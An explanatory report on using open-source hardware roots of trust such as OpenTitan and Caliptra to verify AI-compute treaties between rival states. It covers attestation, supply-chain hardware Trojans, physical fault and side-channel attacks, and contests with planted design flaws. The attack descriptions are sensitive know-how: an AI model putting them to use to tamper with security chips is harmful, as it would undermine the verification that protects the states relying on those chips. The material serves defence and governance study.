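# Open-source and jointly designed hardware roots of trust for treaty use

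## What a hardware root of trust is and why two rival states would need to share one

A hardware root of trust is a small security circuit that holds secret keys, checks the first code a machine runs and signs reports about it. Phones, laptops and servers already contain such circuits, mostly to stop altered software from starting and to let a company confirm what its own machines are running. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that if rival states agreed to limit how they use AI chips, a root of trust attached to each chip could report whether its owner kept to the limit.

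One program can check another, but a corrupted checker gives worthless results, so something has to check the checker, and so on. Engineers end this chain at a "root" in hardware, because an attacker who controls all of a machine's software still cannot rewrite its circuits.

The trusted platform module, or TPM, is a common example. Bloom, Narahari and Simha, in *Fab Forensics*, describe the functions that matter here. A TPM stores the private half of a key pair. The private half makes signatures, and anyone with the public half can check them but cannot make new ones. A TPM also has registers that record what the machine has loaded. Before a piece of code runs, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the code changes, and hands this measurement *m* to the TPM. The TPM joins *m* to the value already in the register and hashes the two together:

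$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The final value depends on every piece of code in the series and the order in which the pieces load. Malicious software that loads late can add to the register, but it cannot produce the value that an untampered startup would have left there.

### One attestation, from challenge to checked signature

An attestation is a device's signed report of its hardware and the code it is running. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a distant server is running approved programs. She sends it a challenge, which is a new random number. The root of trust signs this number and its register value together with its private key and returns the result. The inspector checks the signature against a public key she has on file for a genuine device and confirms that the random number is hers. Then she hashes the approved programs herself, in order, and compares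 her result with the register value.

Without the random number, the server's operator could record an honest report, change the software and then send the old report again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI chips that run only with a valid licence, uses one-time random numbers to prevent this. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*, cloud companies can pass a few attestation results on to their customers, such as confirmation that a device comes from a trusted vendor and has a valid serial number.

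A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed those values. The inspector has to trust that the key has never left the circuit, that the circuit measured the code that actually ran, and that the circuit does nothing else. A company that buys its security chips from a reputable supplier can accept these assumptions, but two governments that spy on each other may not.

### A treaty with a prover and a verifier

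Suppose states A and B agree not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls such a limit a compute threshold, which a treaty could state as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) or as a processing speed. State A then claims that its data centre did not run a training job above the limit. A is the prover, the party whose chips are monitored, and B is the verifier, the party that checks the claim. The roles reverse at B's data centres, so each government has to consider both roles.

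Existing regulation gives B little independent evidence. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that European, American and British policy has relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A neutral inspectorate could inspect the details and publish only a verdict. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power would trust with that much access, and propose a device instead.

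The device has two parts. The guarantee processor is an auditable processor that observes an AI chip and signs statements about the chip's use. The secure enclosure physically houses both the processor and the chip, and either reveals tampering or responds to it, for example by wiping the signing key. Ansari notes that the recommended starting points for the processor are OpenTitan and Caliptra, two openly published root-of-trust designs.

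In the treaty example, B would first challenge each guarantee processor to confirm that it runs the agreed counting program. That program would add up the operations across all the chips used in a job and sign a statement that the total stayed below the limit, without disclosing the total. B accepts the statement because it relies on the root of trust to identify the program that produced it.

A root-of-trust module can report only on chips that carry it, so it would not reveal a secret building full of unmodified chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding undeclared uses as a separate task from checking declared ones. It also describes other sources of evidence, including power meters, staff interviews and national intelligence. Because of these other sources, a flawed module would weaken an agreement but not necessarily cause it to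 fail.

### The verifier's fear and the prover's fear

B fears that the module will sign false reports for A. The simplest way for A to produce such reports is to keep a copy of the private key and sign them on an ordinary computer. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) treat a state under a verification treaty as a covert adversary, one that cheats only when it expects not to be caught, because a state willing to break the treaty openly would not need to deceive anyone. Such a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the work, and it may also have helped design and build the device. For example, one participant could secretly make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular laser attack. Petrie and Aarne concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out.

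A, by contrast, fears a module that leaks A's secrets to B or lets B switch off A's chips. A guarantee processor has to see much of what the AI chip does, and a hidden function could leak some of that information inside legitimate traffic. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) has the prover re-time even the hashes sent to the verifier, because the gaps between messages could also carry information.

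Some proposals openly include a way to switch chips off, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* does with its licences. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a bloc that designs the guarantee processor for its rival's chips might plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

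The two fears call for different remedies. A controls the building, so it can monitor every cable leaving the module and shield the room against radio signals, which limits spying even if the module contains a hidden function. These measures do less against sabotage, because an internal counter can trigger a hidden circuit without any outside signal. B has no comparable protection, because it sees only the reports, which will look normal even if the module is false.

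The two states would need to share a root of trust because B has reason to disbelieve the output of a module that A supplies, and A has reason to keep a module that B supplies out of the building. Either way, the device is unilaterally trusted, meaning that only one side relies on it, usually because that side designed or bought it. A device is mutually trusted when both sides rely on it and each has its own grounds for doing so. B's assurance that its module is harmless does not give A those grounds.

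### From specification to installed chip

Even if both governments have read a design and found nothing wrong with it, many parties handle the chip before it reaches the data centre. The table follows the supply chain that *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) traced for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency. It adds the masks from Bloom and colleagues, and the loading of keys from *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST.

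| Step | What exists at this point | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A document stating what the circuit must do | Its authors, who could write a weakness in as a requirement |
| RTL (register-transfer level) | Human-readable source code that describes what the circuit does | The designers, sellers of ready-made blocks, makers of the editing software |
| Netlist | The list of logic gates and connections that software derives from the RTL | The maker of that software, the supplier of the gate library, an outside design house |
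| Layout | The geometric drawing of every chip layer | The design house, the maker of the layout software, sellers of ready-drawn blocks |
| Masks | The stencils that print each layer | Foundry staff who edit the layout, or a separate mask shop |
| Wafer | A silicon disc carrying many copies of the chip | Foundry staff, who could change the electrical properties of existing transistors |
| Package | The chip in its housing, with pins | The assembly plant, which could add an antenna or substitute another chip |
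| Testing and loading of keys | A working device with its own secrets | Testers who let bad chips through, or anyone who copies the keys |
| Installation | The module in place beside or inside an AI chip | Distributors, shippers and data-centre staff, who could swap it |

Staff at the foundry, the factory that manufactures chips to other parties' designs, routinely change the layout they receive. Bloom and colleagues give the example of widening lines that are too fine for the foundry's machines to print. Because these legitimate edits already make the shapes on the masks differ from the designer's layout, a single rogue employee could hide a malicious edit among them.

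A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture. Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed case outside the laboratory, though they add that a company that found one might keep quiet about it. Researchers have built many Trojans, some in physical chips. The case for worrying about them in a treaty therefore rests on proven feasibility and an obvious motive rather than on confirmed attacks.

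Commercial chip security relies on trusting someone in this long chain. Sisejkovic and colleagues trust the design's owner and suspect everyone downstream. Bloom and colleagues trust the foundry's owner, who has legal and financial obligations to customers, and suspect only individual employees. Neither assumption is safe between rival states, because either owner may answer to the other government.

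The scoring system in the German study makes it possible to see how much hangs on this. It rates the effort *E* of inserting a Trojan tailored to the design, and the Trojan's potential impact *I*, as

$$E = \frac{\kappa}{\tau}, \qquad I = \tau \cdot \delta$$

κ measures how much reverse engineering the attacker must do, from 1 for source code to 5 for a finished device. τ is 1 if the environment is trusted and 2 if not, and δ is 1 without direct access to the design and 2 with it. An employee of the design's owner who tampers with the RTL scores 1 for effort and 2 for impact. An outside design house that does the same scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact, the easiest and most damaging attack in the study. A foundry that alters the layout scores 1.5 for effort and 4 for impact.

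A rival would count the owner's own office as untrusted. With τ at 2, the employee's scores become 0.5 and 4 as well, so the place that commercial practice treats as safest ranks level with the most dangerous one. These scores are rough rankings, not measurements.

Rekhi and colleagues also single out the designer. On their relative scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator (who combines the design's components) and manufacturer rates 10 for severity. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Designers know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger so rare that testers will not find it by chance.

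Sisejkovic and colleagues observe that research usually assumes attackers at different stages act alone, so conspiracies of this sort get little attention. They sketch a joint attack in which an insider reveals what a chip is for, a design house adds a circuit that waits for a radio signal, the assembly plant fits the antenna, and an employee of the customer installs the chip in the chosen aircraft. Separate companies would struggle to organise such an attack, but it would be easier for a state with authority over several of them.

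A treaty also changes the risk at the end of the chain. The German study does not treat end users as typical saboteurs, presumably because customers want their chips to work. Under a treaty, the end user is the prover, which has the module in its own building for years and may have strong reasons to open it.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concluded that none gives sufficient protection alone. A Trojan in silicon cannot be patched like a software flaw, so removing it requires replacing the chip.

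### Three ways to get there

Aarne and Petrie see three broad options for states that want such a device anyway. The quickest is to adopt an existing open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, and put it through international review. Sufficiently suspicious governments might still refuse it because someone else made the design choices.

The two states could instead design a new module together, with each side justifying every choice to the other. This takes longer but makes it harder for either side to hide a weakness in the design.

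The remaining option is to duplicate the function in devices that each side trusts alone. In one version, every signal passes through two processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Cankaya and colleagues avoid a jointly trusted processor by using passive optical splitters to give each side its own copy of the same signal. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* defends this approach, arguing that each side feels safe enough with its own domestic chips and that silicon trusted by both is probably not feasible. The approach requires more work on site. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper with a similar design, nobody has to inspect the inside of a chip, but guards and inspectors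 have to make sure that every device is wired and installed correctly.

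## How OpenTitan and Caliptra work and how much of them is open

OpenTitan and Caliptra are root-of-trust designs whose source code anyone can download. OpenTitan is mainly a discrete module, a security chip on the circuit board beside the processor it protects. Caliptra is an on-die block, a circuit built into a larger chip. Their developers design them for device makers and cloud companies.

Both projects publish the RTL, the tests, the documentation and the firmware, which is the software that runs inside the module. The manufacturer supplies the rest, including the final layout, and usually keeps it secret. A government can therefore read what the circuit is supposed to do, but the public files do not include the complete design of the chip it would install.

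### OpenTitan's processor, boot stages and life cycle

Google and several partners began OpenTitan in 2018. lowRISC, a non-profit company founded at the University of Cambridge, maintains it. The first production chip is code-named Earl Grey.

OpenTitan's datasheet describes Earl Grey as a low-power secure microcontroller. Its processor core, Ibex, uses the openly published RISC-V instruction set. Two copies of the core run in lockstep, so if a laser pulse or voltage spike disturbs one, their results differ and the chip raises an alarm. Separate circuits handle encryption, hashing and random numbers, and a programmable accelerator called OTBN does the large-number arithmetic behind public-key signatures. A key manager derives the chip's secret keys and keeps them out of reach of software.

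The chip starts in stages, which OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* sets out:

1. The processor runs the code in its read-only memory, or ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks the signature on the next stage.
2. The next stage, ROM_EXT, belongs to the "Silicon Creator", the organisation whose public keys went into the chip at the factory. The Creator can update it by signing a new version.
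3. ROM_EXT checks the signature on BL0, the first code that belongs to the "Silicon Owner", whoever currently has control of the device. BL0 then starts the owner's other software.

The chip will not start if these checks fail. Its owner can change during its life, but its Creator stays the same. This makes the Creator's private signing key very powerful, since every chip in that batch will accept any ROM_EXT signed with it. Reading the RTL does not show who holds this key or how well they guard it.

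During startup, the key manager mixes a measurement of each stage into a secret and derives a fresh signing key from the result. The chip issues a certificate for each key, signed with the previous key. An inspector can follow this chain from a certificate made at the factory to one that covers BL0 and the owner's settings. In a treaty, the prover would probably be the Silicon Owner and could install any BL0. If it installed one the inspector did not expect, the last certificate would contain a measurement the inspector did not recognise.

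OpenTitan also has life-cycle states, which control how much access the chip allows. A new chip starts in a test state, where factory staff can load keys and run test programs, and moves to a production state before delivery. Chips that customers return for repair have another state. Code signed with a test key runs in the test and repair states but not in production, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. An inspector would have to confirm the state of every module, because a chip left in the test state would run code that a production chip would not.

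The design also comes in a version called Darjeeling, a block for use inside larger chips. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had loaded keys into a root of trust based on Darjeeling.

### Caliptra's layered keys and measured boot

Microsoft says it established Caliptra with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, a report from soon after the launch, Google and Microsoft had each wanted a different root of trust in the chips they bought, and AMD brought them together on a common one. An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that the Caliptra block takes up well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre chip. CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, hosts the code.

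The developers kept the scope small on purpose. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, centres on giving the chip an identity, recording what it loads and signing reports about both. The identity is a series of keys, each derived from the one before:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives a random *unique device secret*. Fuses, which are memory cells that can change only once, hold its seed in scrambled form. At startup the hardware unscrambles it, uses it and clears it.
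2. From this secret the chip derives its first key pair, IDevID. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half, and this identity lasts for the life of the chip.
3. The owner can then burn extra random bits, called field entropy, into two further sets of fuses. The chip mixes them in to produce a second identity, LDevID.
4. The next key depends on the first changeable code that the chip loads (FMC, for "first mutable code"), and another depends on the firmware that runs afterwards.

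The derivation in step 4 uses HMAC, a hash that takes a secret as well as data, so that nobody without the secret can compute the result. In simplified form:

$$S_{\text{FMC}} = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(S_{\text{LDevID}},\; H(\text{FMC}) \,\|\, \text{security state}\big)$$

*S* is the secret at each layer, and the chip generates a key pair from it. If someone alters the FMC, its hash changes, so the chip derives a different secret and key pair. The ROM does this calculation before the altered code starts, and it signs a certificate containing the new hash. The altered code can therefore sign messages only with a key whose certificate identifies it by that hash. Unlocking the debugging port changes the security state, which changes the derived keys in the same way. The hardware also wipes the secrets it holds when the port is unlocked.

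LDevID protects the owner if someone at the factory copied the unique device secret. A thief with that secret can imitate IDevID but cannot derive an LDevID that includes bits added after delivery. CHIPS Alliance expects the owner to register the new identity when the chip arrives and then reject any other LDevID, even one that IDevID has endorsed. In a treaty, the owner is the prover, so the verifier would want its own inspectors present when the prover adds the bits and registers the key. CHIPS Alliance concedes that the scheme does not help if an attacker reads the fuses later, such as when the chip is away for repair.

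Caliptra's reports about the rest of the chip depend on how the manufacturer integrates it. In *passive mode*, the surrounding chip's startup code hashes each piece of firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra before running that firmware. If the surrounding chip sends a false hash, Caliptra will put a valid signature on it. The specification's threat table lists manipulated measurements from the chip but leaves the mitigation blank. Caliptra's ROM can hold eight measurements before its main firmware starts, and if the surrounding chip sends more, attestation has to stay off until a full restart.

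Version 2.0 added *subsystem mode*, in which Caliptra authenticates and measures the firmware for the chip's management controller before the controller runs it. The controller then requests Caliptra's authorisation for the remaining firmware. This removes much of the need to trust the host's reports, although a verifier would still need to know whether the manufacturer had connected Caliptra as intended.

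The two designs are not fully independent. Google helped found both and, in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), welcomed the adaptation of OpenTitan circuits for Caliptra. If two states used the two designs as checks on each other, a flaw in a shared circuit could affect both.

### Which layers are public

The RTL describes a chip's logic but not its physical layout, so a foundry cannot manufacture the chip from the RTL alone. Software first has to translate the RTL into standard cells, which are predesigned logic gates for a particular manufacturing process, and then place and connect them according to the foundry's design rules. For processes suited to commercial security chips, foundries usually supply the cells and rules under confidentiality agreements, and the main design programs are closed-source commercial products.

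A chip also needs parts that RTL cannot fully describe. Its memory cells and fuses usually come as ready-made layout blocks called macros. It generates random numbers from electrical noise in an analogue circuit, and other analogue circuits detect abnormal voltages or temperatures.

CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification explicitly excludes the integration of foundry components, physical countermeasures, analogue circuits, testing after manufacture and certification. A CHIPS Alliance (2025) slide presentation shows the same boundary as a core inside a wrapper that contains the memories, fuses and noise source. OpenTitan's Earl Grey datasheet describes a "digital wrapper" for an analogue noise source. For the next generation, OpenTitan leaves error correction in the main permanent memory to the vendor.

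The table sets out what a government could read in each project without a private agreement with a manufacturer.

| Layer | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and manuals | Public | Public, with a detailed threat model |
| RTL | Public | Public |
| Tests of the logic | Public | Public |
| ROM code and firmware | Public, except software that an owner writes for itself | Public, for use without changes |
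| Private signing keys | Secret, with the Silicon Creator and the owner | Secret, with the chip maker and the owner |
| Memory and fuse macros | Usually secret; the digital controllers are public | Usually secret |
| Noise source and analogue sensors | Usually secret; the digital wrapper is public | Usually secret |
| Standard cells and design rules | Usually confidential to the foundry and its customers | The same |
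| Netlist and final layout | Usually secret | Usually secret |
| Design software | Mostly commercial, with closed source code | The same |
| Factory testing and key loading | Key formats and states public; factory records private | Manufacturing flow public; factory security outside the specification |
| Surrounding chip | None for Earl Grey, which is a separate chip | Usually proprietary |

OpenTitan's public layers are substantial enough that two governments could download the same version, repeat its tests and add their own. Google says the project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, covering over 90% of the code and of the listed functions, both in individual blocks and in Earl Grey as a whole. Tests with such high coverage reach most of the design but can still miss faults, especially a deliberate weakness with a rare trigger.

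The secret layers matter even though some of them are small. A manufacturer could replace the noise source with a circuit that produces a fixed sequence that only the manufacturer knows. The public logic checks the noise for signs of failure, such as long repeats, but a sequence designed to look random would pass. The manufacturer could then guess keys that anyone reading the RTL would expect to be unpredictable. The public files also wouldn't reveal a fuse macro that leaks the device secret, because they describe what goes into the fuses and what comes out but not how the macro stores it.

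Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) promised a chip with "a fully transparent design and origin". That is a fair description of the digital logic, and Google also names the manufacturer. But the analogue circuits, macros and layout remain private, so the design is not fully transparent to a suspicious government, which would have to negotiate access to those files before it could compare them with a finished chip.

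The table entries for Caliptra describe the reference design, but a customer also needs to know whether a given chip contains that design unaltered. CHIPS Alliance intends manufacturers to adopt the code unchanged. Its board wrote in *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* that it was exploring a conformance or certification programme, which suggests that none existed at the start of the year.

### Where the chips are in late 2026

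Google announced in March 2026 that commercially available Chromebooks contained OpenTitan. The chip is made by Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company that runs its own factories in Taiwan and Singapore, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks*. Google also said that it was working to deploy the chip in its data centres and expected to finish later in 2026. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* repeats that timetable and confirms that a second generation is in development.

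Deployment on this scale is evidence that the design works and that a factory can produce it in quantity. But a laptop owner has little reason to forge the laptop's security reports, while the owner of a treaty module might.

Caliptra's design history is easier to trace than its use in products. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the RTL in October 2025, with circuits for two new cryptographic standards and a system for managing the keys of encrypted drives. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists no newer version. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October industry summit lists talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB interface for loading firmware, and on wider tests developed by lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and others.

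SemiAnalysis reported at the launch that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. It expected the two cloud companies to require it from their suppliers as well. The project's release list does not show whether these plans were carried out, because it tracks versions of the design and not the products that contain them. A verifier could not use it to check whether a particular AI chip contains Caliptra, or which version.

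### The laboratory evaluation of OpenTitan

An outside laboratory, the German applied security research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, has also physically examined OpenTitan engineering samples and production chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes an attacker who has the device and advanced equipment. The researchers etched and milled away the packaging to expose the silicon, and used the faint light that working transistors emit to find the security-critical circuits.

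They then tried to extract keys through side channels, which are unintended signals such as changes in power use. They also used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to make the chip skip or corrupt a step, since a well-timed error can cause a processor to accept an invalid signature. The tests covered the processor, the memory, the encryption circuits and the OTBN accelerator.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures for future chips. The tools are public, so another country's laboratory could repeat the measurements on chips it bought itself. For a treaty, this may matter more than the German laboratory's findings, because a rival government would not have to trust them.

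This evidence has limits. Fraunhofer's public accounts do not say how many attacks succeeded or how much effort they took. The laboratory site is certified at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but the certificate does not cover OpenTitan. Fraunhofer worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton and has since joined the project as its testing partner. It also tested how well the chip resists attack, not whether every transistor matches the published RTL.

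### Cryptography that a software update cannot replace

A root of trust begins with code in ROM, which must include a method for checking signatures. OpenTitan's *ROM* explains that the ROM's contents go into the chip during wafer manufacturing and cannot change afterwards. If someone breaks the signature scheme ten years later, an ordinary update cannot correct the first check.

Both projects guard against this by using two signatures that rely on different mathematics. One is an elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA), a common type today that a large quantum computer could forge. The other is post-quantum, meaning its designers expect it to withstand quantum computers too. When the chip requires both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes.

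| Design | Signatures on startup code | Signatures on attestation certificates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan Earl Grey, now shipping | ECDSA and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hashes | Elliptic-curve |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey 2, in development | ECDSA and ML-DSA, which relies on lattices | Lattice-based support planned |
| Caliptra 2.1 | ECDSA with either ML-DSA or LMS, another hash-based scheme | ECDSA and ML-DSA |

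Earl Grey has room for four public keys of each kind, and the Creator can revoke a key that has leaked. Revocation helps with a stolen key but not with a broken algorithm, because all four keys of a kind use the same algorithm. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a way for integrated versions to patch their ROM in the field, as a backup for rare and critical bugs. For rival states, such a mechanism would bring a risk as well as a benefit, because whoever can authorise a patch can also change the code that everything else depends on.

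Later stages are more flexible. OTBN is programmable, so new software can add signature schemes. Caliptra has a dedicated lattice accelerator called Adams Bridge, so supporting a different scheme, or possibly just a larger key, might require new silicon.

The question became more pressing on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its AI models had found. They concern the family of mathematical problems behind ML-DSA and its companion ML-KEM, which two devices use to agree on a secret key. The main result is a quantum algorithm whose running time for a fixed number of components *k* is roughly

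$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where *n* is the size of each component. As *n* increases, this grows far more slowly than the exponential cost that cryptographers had expected. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing *k*, so they do not grow in the direction where the new algorithm gains its advantage.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. No conceivable computer could do this. Older attacks on the same standards need much less computation, but are still impractical. The panel expects improvements to the new attack soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.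 NIST (2026), which issued the standards, assessed the results and said that it remained confident in the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised companies that already use the standards to do nothing for now, but to prepare for a change of key size or algorithm.

Caliptra and Earl Grey 2 already follow two of CIRG's recommendations by using ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, and combining it with a scheme built on different mathematics. CIRG also recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly, which is harder in a root of trust. If lattice signatures such as ML-DSA were broken, a manufacturer that had chosen LMS for Caliptra's firmware check would still have a sound post-quantum signature for that check. The chip's identity certificates would not have one, because the ROM creates them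 with ECDSA and ML-DSA.

Earl Grey's startup check does not use lattices, so the November results do not affect it. Its attestations are a greater concern, because Google has announced post-quantum attestation only for the second generation, and Earl Grey's cryptographic library offers RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. If the weaknesses include elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker might be able to forge attestations from a module like Earl Grey.

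The inspector's challenge contains a new random number, so a forger gains nothing by breaking the signature after the verifier has stopped relying on the key. But modules in AI data centres might stay in service for years, so the two states would need an agreed way to replace them early. Existing designs with post-quantum attestation are the safer starting point.

### What a treaty module would still need

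Neither project includes logic for assessing what an AI chip is doing. Caliptra helps a chip start and prove its identity, and its specification does not require it to handle data at the speed of the chip's main connections. OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip has a 100-megahertz processor, 128 kibibytes of main working memory and slow connections meant for control signals. It could not inspect even a small fraction of the hundreds of gigabytes per second that recent AI chips exchange with their neighbours.

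For the compute threshold in the earlier example, engineers would therefore have to add a circuit that counts the AI chip's operations. OpenTitan or Caliptra could then sign the count, but the new circuit would lack the years of public testing that the existing designs have had.

Both designs also rely on the owner wanting the device to work properly. Google presents ownership transfer as assurance that "the silicon is working for you", and lets the owner decide when to install updates. Under a treaty, the verifier would need the right to approve the owner's updates, or at least an agreed list of measurements to check them against.

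A state that owns the device can also open it. Caliptra's threat model covers probing from outside but excludes any attack that removes the lid of the package or strips the chip's layers. It strongly recommends defences against induced faults and power measurements, and leaves the physical countermeasures to the manufacturer. OpenTitan has more built-in protection, including scrambled memories and the paired processor cores. Fraunhofer attacked it with the silicon exposed. But a government could buy hundreds of identical chips, destroy most of them while perfecting an attack, and then use that attack on the chip in the treaty device. Proposals for treaty devices therefore put the root of trust inside a secure enclosure, which neither project supplies.

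## Whether publishing a design makes it more trustworthy

Anyone can inspect the RTL of an open root of trust, so each state can have its own experts check it instead of relying on the designer's word. A designer who plants a flaw also risks exposure for as long as the files stay public, which should deter a state that cheats only when it expects to go undetected.

Aarne and Petrie add a commercial reason. Chip companies hurry products to market and compromise on security testing, and their customers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the products are. An unhurried, open process with expert review could therefore produce more secure chips.

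Publishing a design makes it more trustworthy only if qualified people read it and can recognise a deliberate flaw. Publication also gives attackers the design.

### Who reads the code

OpenTitan has more than 300 contributors and over 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, which is used for its RTL and many of its tests. People have filed more than 8,400 issues about the project and its processor core. These figures suggest an active project, but they don't show how thoroughly anyone has searched the design for sabotage.

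IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) describes a search for weaknesses in the controller for OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory, which holds data for secure startup and attestation. The researchers used information-flow tracking, which labels a secret in a simulated circuit and follows everything the secret influences. They found a potential leak and proposed a repair, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to audit an early version of Caliptra in 2023, and NCC Group published its report.

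Contests bring in more people to examine open designs. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh et al., 2026) describes HackTheSilicon, a series of 15 contests held since 2018 with more than 1,600 participants. The organisers plant flaws in an open chip design, recently OpenTitan, and give teams commercial verification tools to find them. The contests create a pool of people who know the code but did not write it.

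Closed security chips have had serious flaws that went unnoticed for years. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that a code library in Infineon's security chips had been generating weak RSA keys since at least 2012. An attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones, and the flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. In 2024 the French company NinjaLab extracted signing keys from Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic signals. Laboratories had missed that weakness for 14 years, through about 80 high-level certification evaluations in which they can examine confidential design documents.

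Confidential review by paid experts can therefore fail for a long time. But publication might not have exposed these flaws sooner. The Heartbleed bug, which leaked the memory of web servers, was in OpenSSL's published code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

Caliptra's recent history supports both sides. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 295 changes that developers made to Caliptra's core firmware after a release in March 2026. It identifies 34 security-relevant flaws that were present in the release and that developers fixed between April and October. Five had public security advisories. People do examine the published code, and the project fixes the flaws they find, but several large companies had still written and published code with these flaws in it. Some of this firmware is permanent ROM code.

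### Whether reviewers recognise a planted flaw

Contests offer a rare test of this question because the organisers know which flaws they planted. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, entered three such contests in 2024 and 2025, each of which used a sabotaged version of OpenTitan. They tried several methods, and the table gives one flaw that each exposed.

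| Planted flaw | Method that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Debugging functions stay on when the chip is in its production state | Simulation, which runs tests on a software model of the chip |
| Parts of an encryption key reach a register that software can read | Formal analysis of information flow |
| The chip skips an integrity check of its ROM under a test condition | Lint, an automatic search for suspicious coding patterns |
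| A fixed setting allows the chip to turn off a defence against power measurements | Review by the language model GPT-4o |
| The random-number source never signals certain failures | Fuzzing, which tries large numbers of automatically varied inputs |

The last flaw would be useful to a saboteur, since a manufacturer that had replaced the noise source would want its alarms silent. But Paria and colleagues give examples of flaws they found and do not count those they missed, so their results do not provide a detection rate.

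They also found that a hashing circuit delayed an error signal until an added counter had passed a threshold. OpenTitan's existing tests exposed this delay, but a real saboteur would choose a rarer trigger. Suppose a hidden circuit waits for one particular 64-bit value, and each of OpenTitan's 40,000 nightly tests tries a million random values. At 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> values a night, it would take more than a million years to work through all 2<sup>64</sup> (about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>) possible values.

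A person reading the RTL might still notice a comparison with an unexplained number. A careful saboteur would therefore make the flaw look like an ordinary mistake or omission, and experts often disagree about those. When MacDonald and colleagues asked Caliptra maintainers to judge AI-generated bug reports, the reviewers agreed on only 51% of the 56 reports that more than one of them saw, which was no better than chance. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own, and another to whether a required safeguard was missing. A designer could defend a safeguard they had deliberately left out as a reasonable difference of opinion.

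Flaws are also easier to find in a contest than they would be under a treaty, because a clean original exists for comparison. Rostami and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two AI models from 2025, on 50 flaws planted in OpenTitan. Given a list of differences from the original code, the models found 83% of the flaws. The researchers then had an AI model reword the code without changing what it did, and the rate fell to 54%. The share of reports that pointed to a real flaw fell from 67% to 16%.

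Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly been comparing texts rather than reasoning about security. The drop in accuracy may exaggerate this, since the rewording created many harmless differences for the models to report. Even so, if a designer builds in a flaw from the start, treaty reviewers have no clean version to compare the design with. They can at least examine each later change individually, because the projects publish their full history.

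### DES and Dual_EC_DRBG

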